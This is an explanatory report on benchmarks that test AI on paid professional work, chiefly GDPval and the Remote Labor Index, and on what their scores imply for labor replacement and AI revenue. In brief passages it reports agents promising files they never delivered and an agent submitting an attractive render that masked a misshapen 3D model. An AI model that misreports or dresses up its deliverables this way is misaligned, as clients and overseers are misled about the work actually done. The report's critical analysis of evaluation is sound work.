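# GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and what tests on paid work imply for AI revenue by 2030

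## Testing AI on work that people are paid to do

Economically grounded evaluations test AI on work that people are paid to do, and each task has a human price or working time attached. OpenAI published an early one, on freelance programming, in February 2025. Broader ones followed that autumn, and their makers hope to learn how much human work AI could take over, and how soon.

Two of the autumn tests gave very different results. In September 2025, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of professional work, reported that experts rated the best AI's output as good as or better than a professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. In October, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, reported that the best AI completed 2.5% of freelance projects to a standard that a client would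 accept. Both teams tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, so the difference does not come from one team using weaker systems. The difference remained in July 2026, when Anthropic's Fable 5 completed 16.1% of the Remote Labor Index projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*.

### How these tests differ from exams and from usage figures

Older AI benchmarks mostly resemble exams. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) gives MMLU as the classic example, with exam-style questions across dozens of subjects. Each question contains everything needed to answer it, and a program can mark the answer. GDPval tests paid work, which is messier. A task may come with as many as 38 reference files, and the answer is a file, such as a slide deck or an engineering drawing. An expert grades it on layout and style as well as correctness.

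Exams also sample the wrong subjects for learning about the labor market. Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, cite an estimate that 39.7% of benchmarking effort goes to topics like mathematics and coding, while related occupations account for 3.5% of US jobs. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, give other reasons why scores outpace economic effects. Benchmark designers often calibrate tests against earlier AI systems rather than people, they prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their systems to the test.

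Attaching a price to tasks does not solve all of these problems, and "price" means different things in different tests. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues multiplied the hours that experts thought a task would take by the median wage in the occupation, which gives an estimated labor cost rather than a price anyone paid. For the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues recorded the cost that each professional reported for the finished project, which is nearer to a market price. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, warns against equating pay or working hours with actual economic return. The warning applies to both methods, since a report that took seven hours to write may be worth nothing or a great deal to the business that ordered it.

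Economists have usually studied AI's economic effects through adoption rates, usage patterns and productivity, which Patwardhan and colleagues call lagging indicators. Electricity, airplanes and computers all took years or decades to spread through the economy because regulations, habits and procedures had to change first. Statistics gathered during such a delay are a poor measure of what the technology can already do. For example, OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) covers 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries and shows what people use ChatGPT for, but not how it would perform on work that nobody has yet thought to give it. Researchers can run a capability test as soon as a new system comes out, but the results don't show whether anyone will buy the system.

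Economists use "exposure" to mean an estimate of how much time AI could save workers on each of their tasks. Wan and colleagues simulated workers using a chatbot, step by step, and estimated that current systems could save substantial time on at least half of the tasks in 47% of US occupations. But they found little use of Claude, Anthropic's AI, for 79% of the tasks with large predicted savings, and concluded that usage lags behind potential. That may be true, but language models played both the chatbot and the workers in their simulation, and simulated workers might find a chatbot more useful than real ones do. Wan and colleagues also caution that exposure doesn't guarantee higher productivity or job losses.

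### From SWE-Lancer to the Remote Labor Index

In February 2025, OpenAI's researchers released SWE-Lancer, a programming test built from jobs on Upwork, an online marketplace where clients hire freelancers, often at an agreed price per job. According to Ben's Bites' *SWE-Lancer*, the test contains 1,488 real software jobs, ranging from $50 bug fixes to $32,000 features and worth $1 million in total. The AI had to produce working solutions in the coding tasks and pick the best of several freelancers' proposals in the manager tasks. It "earned" the payout for each task it got right, and the best performer at launch, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, earned just over $400,000.

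That total slightly overstates how well the system can code. Analytics Vidhya's *OpenAI’s SWE-Lancer Benchmark* (2025) reported that, on a subset worth $500,800, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.2% of the coding tasks and 44.9% of the manager tasks, which involved choosing between other people's proposals. It earned $208,050, or about 42% of the money available. Much of that therefore came from the manager tasks. eWeek's *OpenAI SWE-Lancer Research* quotes the researchers' conclusion that real freelance work "remains challenging for frontier language models".

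In November 2025, OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) reported that the new model scored 79.9% on the SWE-Lancer coding tasks, against 66.3% for the company's preceding coding model. The announcement does not name the subset of tasks, so the comparison with the launch figure is rough. Even so, a test that looked hard in February had lost most of its room to measure further improvement by the end of the year.

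SWE-Lancer used real prices but covered only software engineering. Three of its four authors also worked on GDPval, which covers 44 occupations in nine sectors of the US economy, from nurses to real estate brokers. The Remote Labor Index, released a month after GDPval, kept to freelance work but used whole projects from 23 categories, including architecture, video and game development. *DAYJOB* (2026) has AI produce documents such as appeal letters, credit memos and audit workpapers from mixed records. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe a test that deliberately leaves out government and real estate. It covers fields such as chip design and quantitative trading, where they expect the strongest AI to matter most.

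The research group Epoch AI tests AI on its own staff's regular work. Its results repeat the puzzle of autumn 2025 on a small scale, and they show that an AI can meet most of a task's requirements and still produce work that an employer would send back. In October 2026, Hong and colleagues reported that the leading systems met about two-thirds of the grading criteria on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six systems tested, including the newest, met Epoch's standard for an employee.

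### Models, agents and scaffolds

These tests evaluate AI models and agents. A model is a trained program that receives text or images and produces a response. An agent is a model that works toward a goal in a sequence of steps, such as opening a file, running a command and using the result to choose the next step. The scaffold is the software around the model that makes this possible by supplying its tools, files, time and instructions.

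Building a scaffold involves many small design decisions. In a scaffold that Anthropic used for a programming benchmark, the editing tool replaces a passage in a file only if exactly one passage matches the text the model supplies. Otherwise the model receives an error message and can try again. A different rule would have led to different mistakes and perhaps a different score.

A score therefore measures a model and its scaffold together. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-5 completed 1.7% of the projects in a scaffold that worked through typed commands and 0.8% in one that operated a computer by screen and mouse. On the 230 projects used for scoring, that is about four successes against two, too few to show how much the scaffold mattered.

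At the end of a task, the agent hands in a deliverable, the finished file or set of files that a client or employer asked for. In both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, people compare it with a reference deliverable, which a paid professional made.

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index classify work differently. GDPval uses O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes occupations and their tasks. Wan and colleagues count 1,016 occupations and 18,796 tasks in its current version. Software developers have 17 of these tasks, including one to analyze users' needs and judge whether a design is feasible. Mazeika and colleagues tried O*NET for the Remote Labor Index but found it a poor fit, because some of its activities are vague, such as "Read materials to determine needed actions", and its occupations describe the continuing duties of long-term staff. They instead used Upwork's classification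 of the work its clients buy, which has 12 broad categories and 64 narrower ones.

### Tasks, projects and jobs

Accountants are among GDPval's 44 occupations, and an imaginary one at a small firm can show how much the unit of work matters. A task is one bounded piece of work, such as a spreadsheet that reconciles a client's bank statements with its invoices. The request is clear, the files exist, and a colleague could check the result. A project is everything the client has ordered for an agreed fee, in this case the annual accounts. It includes the spreadsheet, the financial statements, the notes and the tax schedule, which all have to agree with one another. The job is the accountant's continuing position. It includes serving dozens of clients, taking the call in which an owner mentions in passing a loan from a relative, deciding how to treat that loan, and signing to take responsibility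 for the result.

If AI does an accountant's spreadsheets perfectly, the accountant saves some hours each week but still has to make the calls and sign off on the work. The firm still needs accountants, but it may need fewer. If AI saves everyone a sixth of their week, five people can do the work of six, so the firm can replace labor without automating anyone's whole job. Tests of tasks are therefore useful for judging how much labor AI could replace, even though jobs involve more than those tasks, but a score of 50% doesn't mean that half of all jobs will disappear.

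Neither GDPval nor the Remote Labor Index measures whether AI can do a whole job. OpenAI concedes in its GDPval announcement that most jobs are "more than just a collection of tasks that can be written down". Its example is a lawyer who has to talk to a client before deciding that a legal brief is the right way to help. GDPval leaves out such conversations and puts the full context of each task into the request. The Remote Labor Index covers whole projects, but it also excludes work that requires dealing with the client or belonging to a team. The paper notes that an AI with a perfect score could still do worse than people at the kinds of remote work the test leaves out.

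### Revenue from replaced labor and revenue from tools

The same distinction applies to revenue. Labor-replacing revenue is money paid to AI developers for work that people would otherwise have been paid to do. If a client leaves the accountant's firm and pays an AI developer to produce its annual accounts, the developer receives money that would have gone to accountants. If the firm buys a subscription so that its staff finish sooner, and keeps all of them, it pays the fee in addition to their wages, and the fee is revenue from assisting workers. The model may be the same in both cases. The firm that goes from six accountants to five falls in between, because part of the sixth salary now pays for software.

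According to Scale AI, the Remote Labor Index shows whether AI can "be the freelancer" rather than assist with parts of a project. Mazeika and colleagues take GDPval's results as evidence that AI can assist workers, but say they don't measure whether it can complete a project. They have a competing test to promote, but OpenAI's list of GDPval's limitations largely supports their reading.

Early evidence on actual use suggested that AI was assisting workers more than replacing them. Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025) reported that Upwork workers who used AI to augment their work outnumbered those who used it to automate their work by more than two to one, and that managers trusted people, with or without AI, more than the output of AI alone. Those figures date from June 2025, and several generations of models have been released since. They also leave out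 clients who let AI do the work and never post the job, because they count only how workers use AI.

AI companies' potential revenue by 2030 is much higher if they sell finished work than if they sell tools. An employer who buys a tool still pays the worker, and is unlikely to pay more for the tool than the saved time is worth. An employer who buys finished work can spend what the worker would have been paid, which is far more. People in GDPval's 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. A company whose 2030 plan depends only on selling tools can do well with AI that drafts work for someone else to check, but earning a share of that $3 trillion requires AI that delivers work customers accept in place of a person's.

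Even then the developer would not collect the whole wage. The median project in the Remote Labor Index cost $200 when a professional did it. The agents tested at launch cost an average of $2.34 per attempt, though most attempts failed. The price of acceptable AI work will settle somewhere in that range, depending on competition between developers. SWE-Lancer and the Remote Labor Index count an AI's "earnings" at the human price, so they measure the value of the labor replaced. A developer's income from the same work could be a small fraction of that.

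## Matching an expert on a single deliverable

Each GDPval task requires a single deliverable, such as the accountant's spreadsheet. Experts compare the AI's version with a professional's without knowing which is which. The best model won or tied just under half of these comparisons at launch and about 85% by April 2026. These rates don't measure how much of the work would be good enough for an employer to use.

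### Making the tasks

OpenAI paid experienced professionals to write the tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues required at least four years in the occupation, and those hired averaged 14. About one applicant in ten passed the screening, which included a video interview, a background check and a quiz. Each professional wrote a request based on their own past work, attached any files it needed and supplied a finished version, which became the reference deliverable. OpenAI describes some of these deliverables as actual work products and others as similar pieces constructed for the test.

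New writers first had to write a practice task that satisfied an experienced reviewer. An AI model then screened each submission for obvious problems, such as a request for only five minutes' work, though writers could ignore its feedback. A generalist checked the task against the project's rules. A reviewer from the same occupation judged whether it was typical of the job and whether a colleague could complete it with the information given. A third reviewer sent the task back for changes until it was good enough. Each task went through at least three human reviews, and the average was five.

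This produced 1,320 tasks, 30 for each of the 44 occupations. OpenAI published the requests and reference files for 220 of them, five per occupation, and the paper's scores come from this "gold subset". The average task would take a professional seven hours according to the paper's main text and 9.5 hours according to an appendix, but a few very long tasks raise the average. Half of the gold tasks would take five hours or less, and the longest would take 100.

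### A reservations manual for a golf club

A poster by Patwardhan and colleagues for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, includes the full text of one request. The model must act as a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii. The club offers a secondary membership that lets new or prospective members stay on the property while they buy or build a house, and the concierges handle the bookings. It must write a standard procedure for entering these bookings, as a PDF for the whole team. One attached Word file lists the steps and another contains screenshots of the software. The PDF has to include every step, use the screenshots to guide the reader, look professionally branded and work in print and on a screen.

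A model might drop a step, put a screenshot beside the wrong instruction or let a picture run off the edge of the page, and an experienced concierge would probably notice any of these errors. But the hard part of writing a procedure is often finding out what people actually do, and in this task someone had already written that down.

### Grading

For the launch results, Patwardhan and colleagues ran each model three times on each gold task and had three experts grade every output, which makes nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. The graders came from the relevant occupation. They read the request and the reference files, ranked unlabeled deliverables from models and people, and explained their choices in writing. Each comparison took over an hour on average, so grading one model took roughly 2,000 hours of expert time.

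The graders could sometimes guess which version came from a machine, because OpenAI removed model names from the files but did not alter the style or content. OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. These clues could have influenced the judgment of a grader who disliked or admired AI.

### What the win-or-tie rate counts

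A grader judges the AI's deliverable to be better than the professional's, as good as it, or worse. The win-or-tie rate is the share of comparisons in which the AI's deliverable is judged better or as good. OpenAI treats 50% as parity with experts. If two equally skilled professionals did the same tasks and graders always had to choose between them, each would win half the time.

Parity in this sense measures how often experts prefer the AI's version, so a score of 50% doesn't show how much of its work is usable. A model could narrowly lose every comparison even if all its work were usable. It could also win half of them with poor work if the professional's versions were poor too.

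Even as a measure of relative quality, the 50% line is only approximate. The win-or-tie rate counts every tie in the AI's favor, so true parity is above 50% and rises as ties become more common. If graders call a share T of the comparisons a tie, two equally skilled professionals would each win (1 − T)/2 of them outright and have a win-or-tie rate of (1 + T)/2. That is 60% if a fifth of the comparisons are ties.

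The professionals, however, had an advantage, because whoever made the reference deliverable had also written the request and knew exactly what it meant. An equally skilled colleague who saw only the request and the files might have scored somewhat below parity. OpenAI did not report a score for such a colleague, which would have been a useful comparison.

The paper is also inconsistent about ties. Patwardhan and colleagues call their main measure the "win rate", and their headline result counts both wins and ties. But an appendix defines the win rate as how often graders rate the model's deliverable better, which would exclude ties, and gives GPT-5 a rate of 39.0%. That figure probably includes ties despite the definition, because OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) later reported 38.8% wins or ties for GPT-5 and 35.5% clear wins. The paper also uses the label "win rate" for its results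 by sector, file type and task length, and the accompanying text doesn't specify whether ties count.

### The launch results

Claude Opus 4.1 had the top launch score of the seven models tested, at 47.6%. Gizmodo reported 38.8% for GPT-5 and 12.4% for GPT-4o. OpenAI's score had therefore tripled in little more than a year, from GPT-4o in spring 2024 to GPT-5 in summer 2025. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote in their 2025 preprint that models matched or beat the experts in "just over half" of the tasks. In the version published at ICLR, they corrected this to "just under half", which fits the 47.6%.

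The strongest models came close to matching experts in government, retail and wholesale trade, while in some other sectors every model did badly. By occupation, Gizmodo reported particularly good results for rental clerks, inventory clerks, sales managers and software developers. The occupational results need some caution because each rests on five tasks. Nine comparisons per task reduce the noise from graders and from the model's luck on one attempt, but five tasks still can't represent everything that a sales manager writes.

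Claude did best on every file type except plain text, where GPT-5 led. Patwardhan and colleagues attribute Claude's lead on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides to its better visual sense, and note that GPT-5 was better at following instructions. They warn that plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations than tasks with elaborate files, so the difference in results may partly reflect the subject matter.

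Win rates were highest on tasks that would take a person less than two hours, and fell steadily as tasks got longer. A longer task has more parts, and a grader may reject the whole deliverable because of one part. Long tasks may also come from harder occupations or involve more difficult files, and the paper does not separate these effects. Whatever the cause, if the work an employer wants to hand over is longer than the typical gold task, the average score overstates how well the models would do it.

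Patwardhan and colleagues also sorted the graders' written reasons into types of failure, of which missing material and wrong formats were the most common. Graders cited missing deliverables, content or visuals, or a wrong format, in about 10% of GPT-5's samples, unusable files or broken formatting in about 6%, and factual errors in about 2%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 left something out or used the wrong format in about 23% of samples, and sometimes promised a file they never delivered.

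These specific complaints apply to at most 18% of GPT-5's samples, yet GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons. In many of the remaining losses, the grader may simply have preferred the professional's version.

### How bad the losing work was

Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI took deliverables on which GPT-5 had lost to the professional and asked other experts from the occupation how serious the failure was. The most common rating, at 48%, was "acceptable but subpar". About 26% of the ratings were "bad", meaning unfit for use but not dangerous, and about 3% were "catastrophic", meaning that using the deliverable would do harm, for example by giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud. In the remaining 23%, the second expert thought GPT-5's version was better than the professional's.

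These ratings and the 61% loss rate give a rough estimate of how much of GPT-5's work was usable. If 29% of the losses were bad or catastrophic, that is about 18% of all its deliverables. The other 82%, more than twice its win-or-tie rate of 39%, were at least acceptable. The estimate is probably somewhat too high, because nobody rated the deliverables that won or tied, and some of those may have beaten a poor reference without being fit for use. According to OpenAI, one judge praised a later model's output for looking like the work of a professional company but still found "some minor errors to correct".

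The same arithmetic puts catastrophic results at just under 2% of all deliverables, so a firm that handed over a thousand such tasks could expect about 18. The win-or-tie rate doesn't show this risk, because a wrong diagnosis and a slightly dull slide deck each count as one loss. A model could raise its score by improving its slides while making just as many dangerous errors. For someone deciding whether to let AI work unsupervised, the severity ratings are more informative than the headline score, and it would help to have them for newer models.

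### Shorter requests and better instructions

Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much the models depended on detailed requests by shortening the prompts to an average of 42% of their original length. The short versions left out details such as where to find particular data in the reference files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. In the golf club task, the short prompt might include the request for a booking procedure but not the name of the file that held the steps. Expert graders rated GPT-5's work lower on the shortened prompts, and the model's main difficulty was working out the missing context.

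The size of that drop is hard to relate to the main results, because OpenAI ran the experiment on an earlier version of the gold subset. But its direction matters for any estimate of replaced labor, because a manager who has to write a full page of instructions before the AI can begin is still doing part of the job. However, experts rated 89% of the tasks as well specified, meaning the instructions were about as clear and detailed as in real work. Perhaps many real requests are that clear by the time they reach the person who carries them out, and the confusion comes earlier.

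OpenAI also tried to raise GPT-5's score with better instructions, a form of elicitation, which is the effort to get a model's best performance in a test. Many of GPT-5's failures were formatting errors, and black squares appeared in more than half of its PDFs. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a general prompt telling it to convert its files to images and look at them before submitting. They also had it make four versions, and another copy of GPT-5 picked the best. The share of runs in which it inspected its own work rose from 15% to 97%, the black squares disappeared, and its win rate rose by five percentage points. The share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%.

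Letting the models reason for longer also helped, by up to 6.1 points for GPT-5 and 4.3 for o3, an earlier OpenAI model. An employer with a good setup might therefore have gotten better results from GPT-5 than its 39% launch score, while a hurried request would have produced worse ones.

### How far graders agree

Experts often disagreed about which deliverable was better. Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict as 1 if the grader preferred the model's version, 0 if the grader preferred the person's and 0.5 for a tie. They defined agreement between two graders as 1 minus the difference between their scores, so opposite preferences count as 0, and a preference and a tie count as 0.5. Average agreement between experts was 70.8%, which is only modest because choosing by coin toss would give 50%.

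Some of the disagreement must be a matter of taste. Whatever its cause, disagreement pulls scores toward 50%. A model whose work is usually a little worse than a professional's will win some comparisons because a particular grader happens to prefer it, and a model whose work is usually better will lose some because a grader happens to prefer the professional's. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work graders could most easily tell from a professional's. It is probably lowest where the two versions are close in quality, which is also where a claim of parity depends on it most.

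OpenAI trained an automated judge, an AI model that compares deliverables in place of people, using GPT-5 and a scoring guide that experts wrote for each task. It agreed with the human experts 65.7% of the time, five points less than the experts agreed with each other. If chance agreement is 50%, the judge's agreement beyond chance was about a quarter lower than the experts'. It was also less reliable on the work of capable OpenAI models, which fits earlier evidence that models tend to favor their own output. OpenAI excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the judge had no internet access, could run only Python and handled sound poorly. OpenAI released the judge as an experimental service and said it was not reliable enough to replace expert graders.

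### Scores since the launch

In December 2025, GPT-5.2 became the first OpenAI model to pass parity. OpenAI reported a win-or-tie rate of 70.9% for the standard version, GPT-5.2 Thinking, and 74.1% for the more expensive GPT-5.2 Pro, which still had the top score in February 2026. OpenAI also reported clear wins and a score with no ties allowed, which show where the improvement came from. In the table, ties are the difference between the first two columns.

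| Model | Wins or ties | Clear wins | Ties | Score with no ties allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.8% | 35.5% | 3.3% | 37.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 70.9% | 49.8% | 21.1% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 60.0% | 14.1% | 67.6% |

From GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 Thinking, the win-or-tie rate rose by 32 points, about 18 from ties and 14 from clear wins. Ties increased either because the AI's work had become harder to tell from a professional's or because graders had begun to use the tie option more freely. With 21.1% ties, two equally skilled professionals would each have a win-or-tie rate of about 61%. GPT-5.2 Thinking had therefore passed the experts on these tasks by roughly 10 points, about half the 21-point lead suggested by comparing its headline rate with 50%. Its score with no ties allowed gives a similar lead, 11 points above 50%.

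Some of the gain may also have come from new tools or from training aimed at the test. OpenAI notes that GPT-5.2 Thinking had tools in ChatGPT that GPT-5 lacked. When GDPval came out, OpenAI also disclosed that training an experimental version of GPT-5 for the test had improved its performance. If later models had similar training, their scores could overstate how well they do on tasks that differ from GDPval's. But training on this kind of work should carry over to some extent, just as an office worker who practices making clear spreadsheets gets better at making them.

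The next official scores were higher again. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported 84.9% wins or ties for GPT-5.5 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4. It also reported 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, so OpenAI's models were no longer the only ones to have reached parity. The Pro versions of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than the standard ones, at 82.3% and 82.0%.

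Scores in the 80s may be close to the highest that this kind of grading can produce. If one deliverable in each pair really is better and each grader independently picks the wrong one 18% of the time, two graders would agree about 70% of the time, much as OpenAI's experts did. A model whose work was always better would then win only 82% of its comparisons. This calculation is crude because it treats differences in taste as mistakes and ignores ties, but it suggests that some of GPT-5.5's remaining losses come from disagreement among graders rather than from worse work, and that the test can show little further progress.

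OpenAI's next two flagship announcements gave no new win-or-tie rate. In July, *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reported results from a different version of the test, and in September, *GPT-6 Astra* listed neither version among its results. OpenAI still used GDPval in December, when *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), by its economists, related gains in GDPval scores to business use.

### GDPval-AA: models against models

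The version in the July announcement is GDPval-AA, from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently. Models do GDPval tasks, and an automated judge compares their deliverables with one another instead of with a professional's and picks the better one. This avoids paying expert graders. It also avoids the ceiling, because a strong new model is compared with other strong models. Patwardhan and colleagues had already written that better models could one day replace the human baseline.

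These comparisons give each model an Elo score, a relative rating like those used in chess. If one model is d points ahead of another, its expected chance of winning a comparison is 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). A lead of 100 points means a 64% chance, and a lead of 400 means about 91%. OpenAI listed GPT-5.6 Sol at 1,748 on the second version of GDPval-AA and GPT-5.5 at 1,494, so the judge should prefer Sol's work to GPT-5.5's about 81% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, at 1,760, was practically level with Sol.

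These Elo scores can't show parity with people, because they compare models only with each other. Only the differences between scores are meaningful, and the ratings could be the same whether every model on the list was better or worse than every professional. Sol's large lead over GPT-5.5 is good evidence of improvement by the judge's standards, but it can't be converted into a win-or-tie rate against experts.

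The two tests also show different gaps between models. Against professionals, GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of comparisons and Gemini 3.1 Pro 67.3%. If the models and professionals were rated on one Elo scale, with ties counted as wins, those rates would put GPT-5.5 about 175 points ahead of Gemini. On GDPval-AA, the preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro was 531 points behind GPT-5.5, which implies odds of about 21 to 1 that GPT-5.5 would win a comparison between them. An automated judge's preferences may be more consistent than those of a varied group of experts, which would widen the gap. Gemini may also have performed worse in the scaffold that Artificial Analysis used.

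A change in this rating may not reflect a change in the quality of a model's work. GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on GDPval-AA, so the judge would be expected to prefer Astra's work in about 44% of comparisons between the two. Yet OpenAI reported that Astra beat Sol on other tests of professional work, including AutomationBench, where it scored 41.4% against Sol's 18.1%. OpenAI had trained Astra to include only the context that matters in a document, and a judge that favors fuller documents might mark it down for that, though this is only a guess. Expert graders could settle whether Astra's deliverables are worse than Sol's or the automated judge just rates them lower.

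## Completing a whole project that a client would accept

A high win-or-tie rate means that experts like the AI's work about as much as a professional's, but a client also has to decide whether to accept it. In the Remote Labor Index, evaluators make that decision for whole freelance projects. The best agent completed 2.5% of them in October 2025 and 41.3% in November 2026. But testers gave agents much more time, money and software over that period, so better models may not explain all of the improvement.

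### Buying finished work

Mazeika and colleagues built the test from work that freelancers had already done. They recruited 358 people on Upwork, who had completed an average of 89 jobs there, and paid them between $15 and $200 for each old project. Fewer projects came from other sources, including finished work that its makers had put online. The researchers kept 240 of the initial 550 projects, after checking that each was complete, that its files would open in a web browser and that a freelancer could do it without talking to the client.

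Each project has a brief that describes the work, a folder of input files and the professional's finished deliverable. The professionals reported how long the work took and what they earned, or a fair price for making it again. The average project took 28.9 hours and cost $632.60, but the medians were 11.5 hours and $200. The averages are higher because a few very large projects took up to 450 hours and cost up to $22,500.

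These figures are approximate because freelancers often rounded them, and 5% of the projects have no price and 16% have no working time. Mazeika and colleagues did not adjust the prices for inflation, so the same work would probably cost more today, although most of the projects with a known date were less than five years old.

The researchers made sure every brief contained all the necessary information and rewrote it under the same three headings: the work, the materials provided and the files to deliver. This makes the test repeatable, but real clients are often less thorough. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even a high score on tasks this self-contained would not imply that AI could automate a profession.

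The researchers published only ten of the 240 projects and kept the other 230 private to keep them out of AI training data. They say they score models on the private 230. But the scores on Scale AI's public leaderboard all match a whole number of projects out of 240, and most do not match one out of 230. For example, 6.25% is exactly 15 out of 240. The scores therefore probably include the ten public projects, and a model that had trained on those could gain up to four percentage points.

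### Redesigning an apartment

In one project, a client wanted three bathroom designs and six furniture layouts for an apartment. The client supplied 12 files, including a scanned floor plan, photographs and measurements. Each bathroom design needed at least three realistic images, a board showing the materials, and a 3D model. Each furniture layout needed a plan with dimensions in feet and inches, although the scanned plan was metric. The freelancer also had to choose a final layout, draw its lighting, electrical outlets and floor finishes, and trace the scanned plan as a clean technical drawing.

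Many of these files depend on one another. If the traced plan has a wall in the wrong place, a sofa that fits on paper may not fit in the room, and the lighting plan will be wrong too.

An agent gets the same brief and files as the freelancer, plus a list of formats the evaluators can open. When the benchmark launched, the agent's instructions also told it not to ask questions. Three evaluators each open the agent's finished files alongside the freelancer's and give one of three ratings. A 1 means the AI's work falls short of the freelancer's and a reasonable client would reject it. A 2 means it satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's work and the client would accept it, and a 3 means it is also better overall. The majority verdict decides whether the project counts as completed.

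The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (July 2026) shows what three newer models produced for this apartment. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of the bathroom. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was misshapen and had no surface materials. The picture could easily have fooled an evaluator who looked at nothing else. Claude Fable 5 drew a more accurate floor plan and built a more detailed 3D model, but its work still wasn't good enough for a client to accept.

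When the Remote Labor Index launched, its evaluators spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each verdict, compared with over an hour for a GDPval comparison. They could stop as soon as they found a flaw that made the work unusable, and at launch such flaws were often obvious. Unlike GDPval's graders, they knew which version was the freelancer's. They were trained to tolerate small flaws in the AI's work if the freelancer's work had similar ones.

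The researchers first tried scoring with detailed checklists, but gave these up because a deliverable could satisfy its checklist and still look unprofessional, especially in design work.

### Four ways to measure success

The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which the AI's work gets a 2 or a 3. It weights a $50 project the same as a $5,000 one and gives no credit for work that is nearly good enough.

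The Elo score does give credit for partial progress. Evaluators compare two agents' attempts at the same project and choose the one closer to what a client would accept. If both are acceptable, they choose the better one. The scale sets human professionals' score at 1,000.

However, Elo scores are a poor guide to how often an agent succeeds. Manus, the commercial agent with the best results at launch, scored 509, which is 491 points below the professionals. Under the Elo formula, that gap implies about a 5.6% chance of matching or beating them, but Manus did so on 2.5% of projects. The researchers fitted one set of ratings to all the comparisons, including those between AI agents, so the ratings don't exactly reproduce any one agent's results against people.

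"Dollars earned" is the total price that humans charged for the projects an agent completed. Manus earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or about 1.2%, which is less than half its automation rate. The six projects it completed were worth $287 on average, compared with $632.60 for the whole test.

This doesn't necessarily mean that AI was better at cheap projects. Half of the projects cost $200 or less, and much of the total value is in a few expensive ones, so six projects picked at random would probably include none of those. If Manus had completed the $22,500 project, it would have earned 13 times as much from it as from its six successes together.

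The last measure, autoflation, is the percentage fall in the cost of the whole set of projects when each is done by the cheapest acceptable method, human or AI:

autoflation = 1 − Σ min(H, A) / Σ H

H is the human price of a project, and A is the lowest cost at which any tested agent completed it. If every agent failed, A is infinite and the formula uses H. The table applies the formula to three invented projects and two invented agents.

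| Project | Freelancer | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Cheapest acceptable method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logo | $100 | $5 | $3 | $3 |
| Data dashboard | $300 | $10 | Failed | $10 |
| 3D animation | $1,600 | Failed | Failed | $1,600 |
| Total | $2,000 | | | $1,613 |

Autoflation is 1 − 1,613/2,000, or about 19%. Agent 1 completed two of the three projects, so its automation rate is 67%, but it earned only $400 of the $2,000. Most of the money was for the animation, which neither agent could make.

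Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, one of the test's public leaderboards, describes another measure, "cost savings", which is the percentage saved on each project, averaged over all projects. Agent 1 saves 95% on the logo, 97% on the dashboard and nothing on the animation, so its cost savings are 64%. This is more than three times the autoflation figure because the small logo job counts as much as the animation. Neither measure includes the costs of failed attempts or of checking the work, which also affect whether trying AI first saves money.

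### Launch scores

| Agent | Automation rate | Projects completed | Elo score | Dollars earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | 6 | 509 | $1,720 |
| Grok 4 | 2.1% | 5 | 468 | $858 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | 5 | 441 | $1,280 |
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | 4 | 436 | $1,180 |
| ChatGPT agent | 1.3% | 3 | 454 | $520 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | 2 | 411 | $210 |

The project counts follow from the published percentages. They are too small to rank the agents reliably, and different measures give different orders. GPT-5 completed one project fewer than Grok 4 but earned more money, and ChatGPT agent had a higher Elo score than Claude Sonnet 4.5 despite completing fewer projects.

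Mazeika and colleagues sorted the evaluators' written reasons from about 400 evaluations into four types of failure. They found that 45.6% of deliverables were of poor quality, 35.7% were incomplete, 17.6% had corrupted or empty files, and 14.8% had inconsistencies, such as a house that changed its appearance from one view to the next. The figures add up to more than 100% because some deliverables had more than one problem.

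Some of the failures were crude. One agent delivered a video of about eight seconds when the client wanted eight minutes, and others submitted childlike drawings made of simple shapes. However, nearly all the deliverables failed and fewer than half had a quality problem, so many must have failed because of missing parts, broken files or contradictions between files. A careful freelancer would find many such mistakes by opening the files before sending them. But the researchers observed that agents often could not check their own work, particularly when it involved sound, images or interaction.

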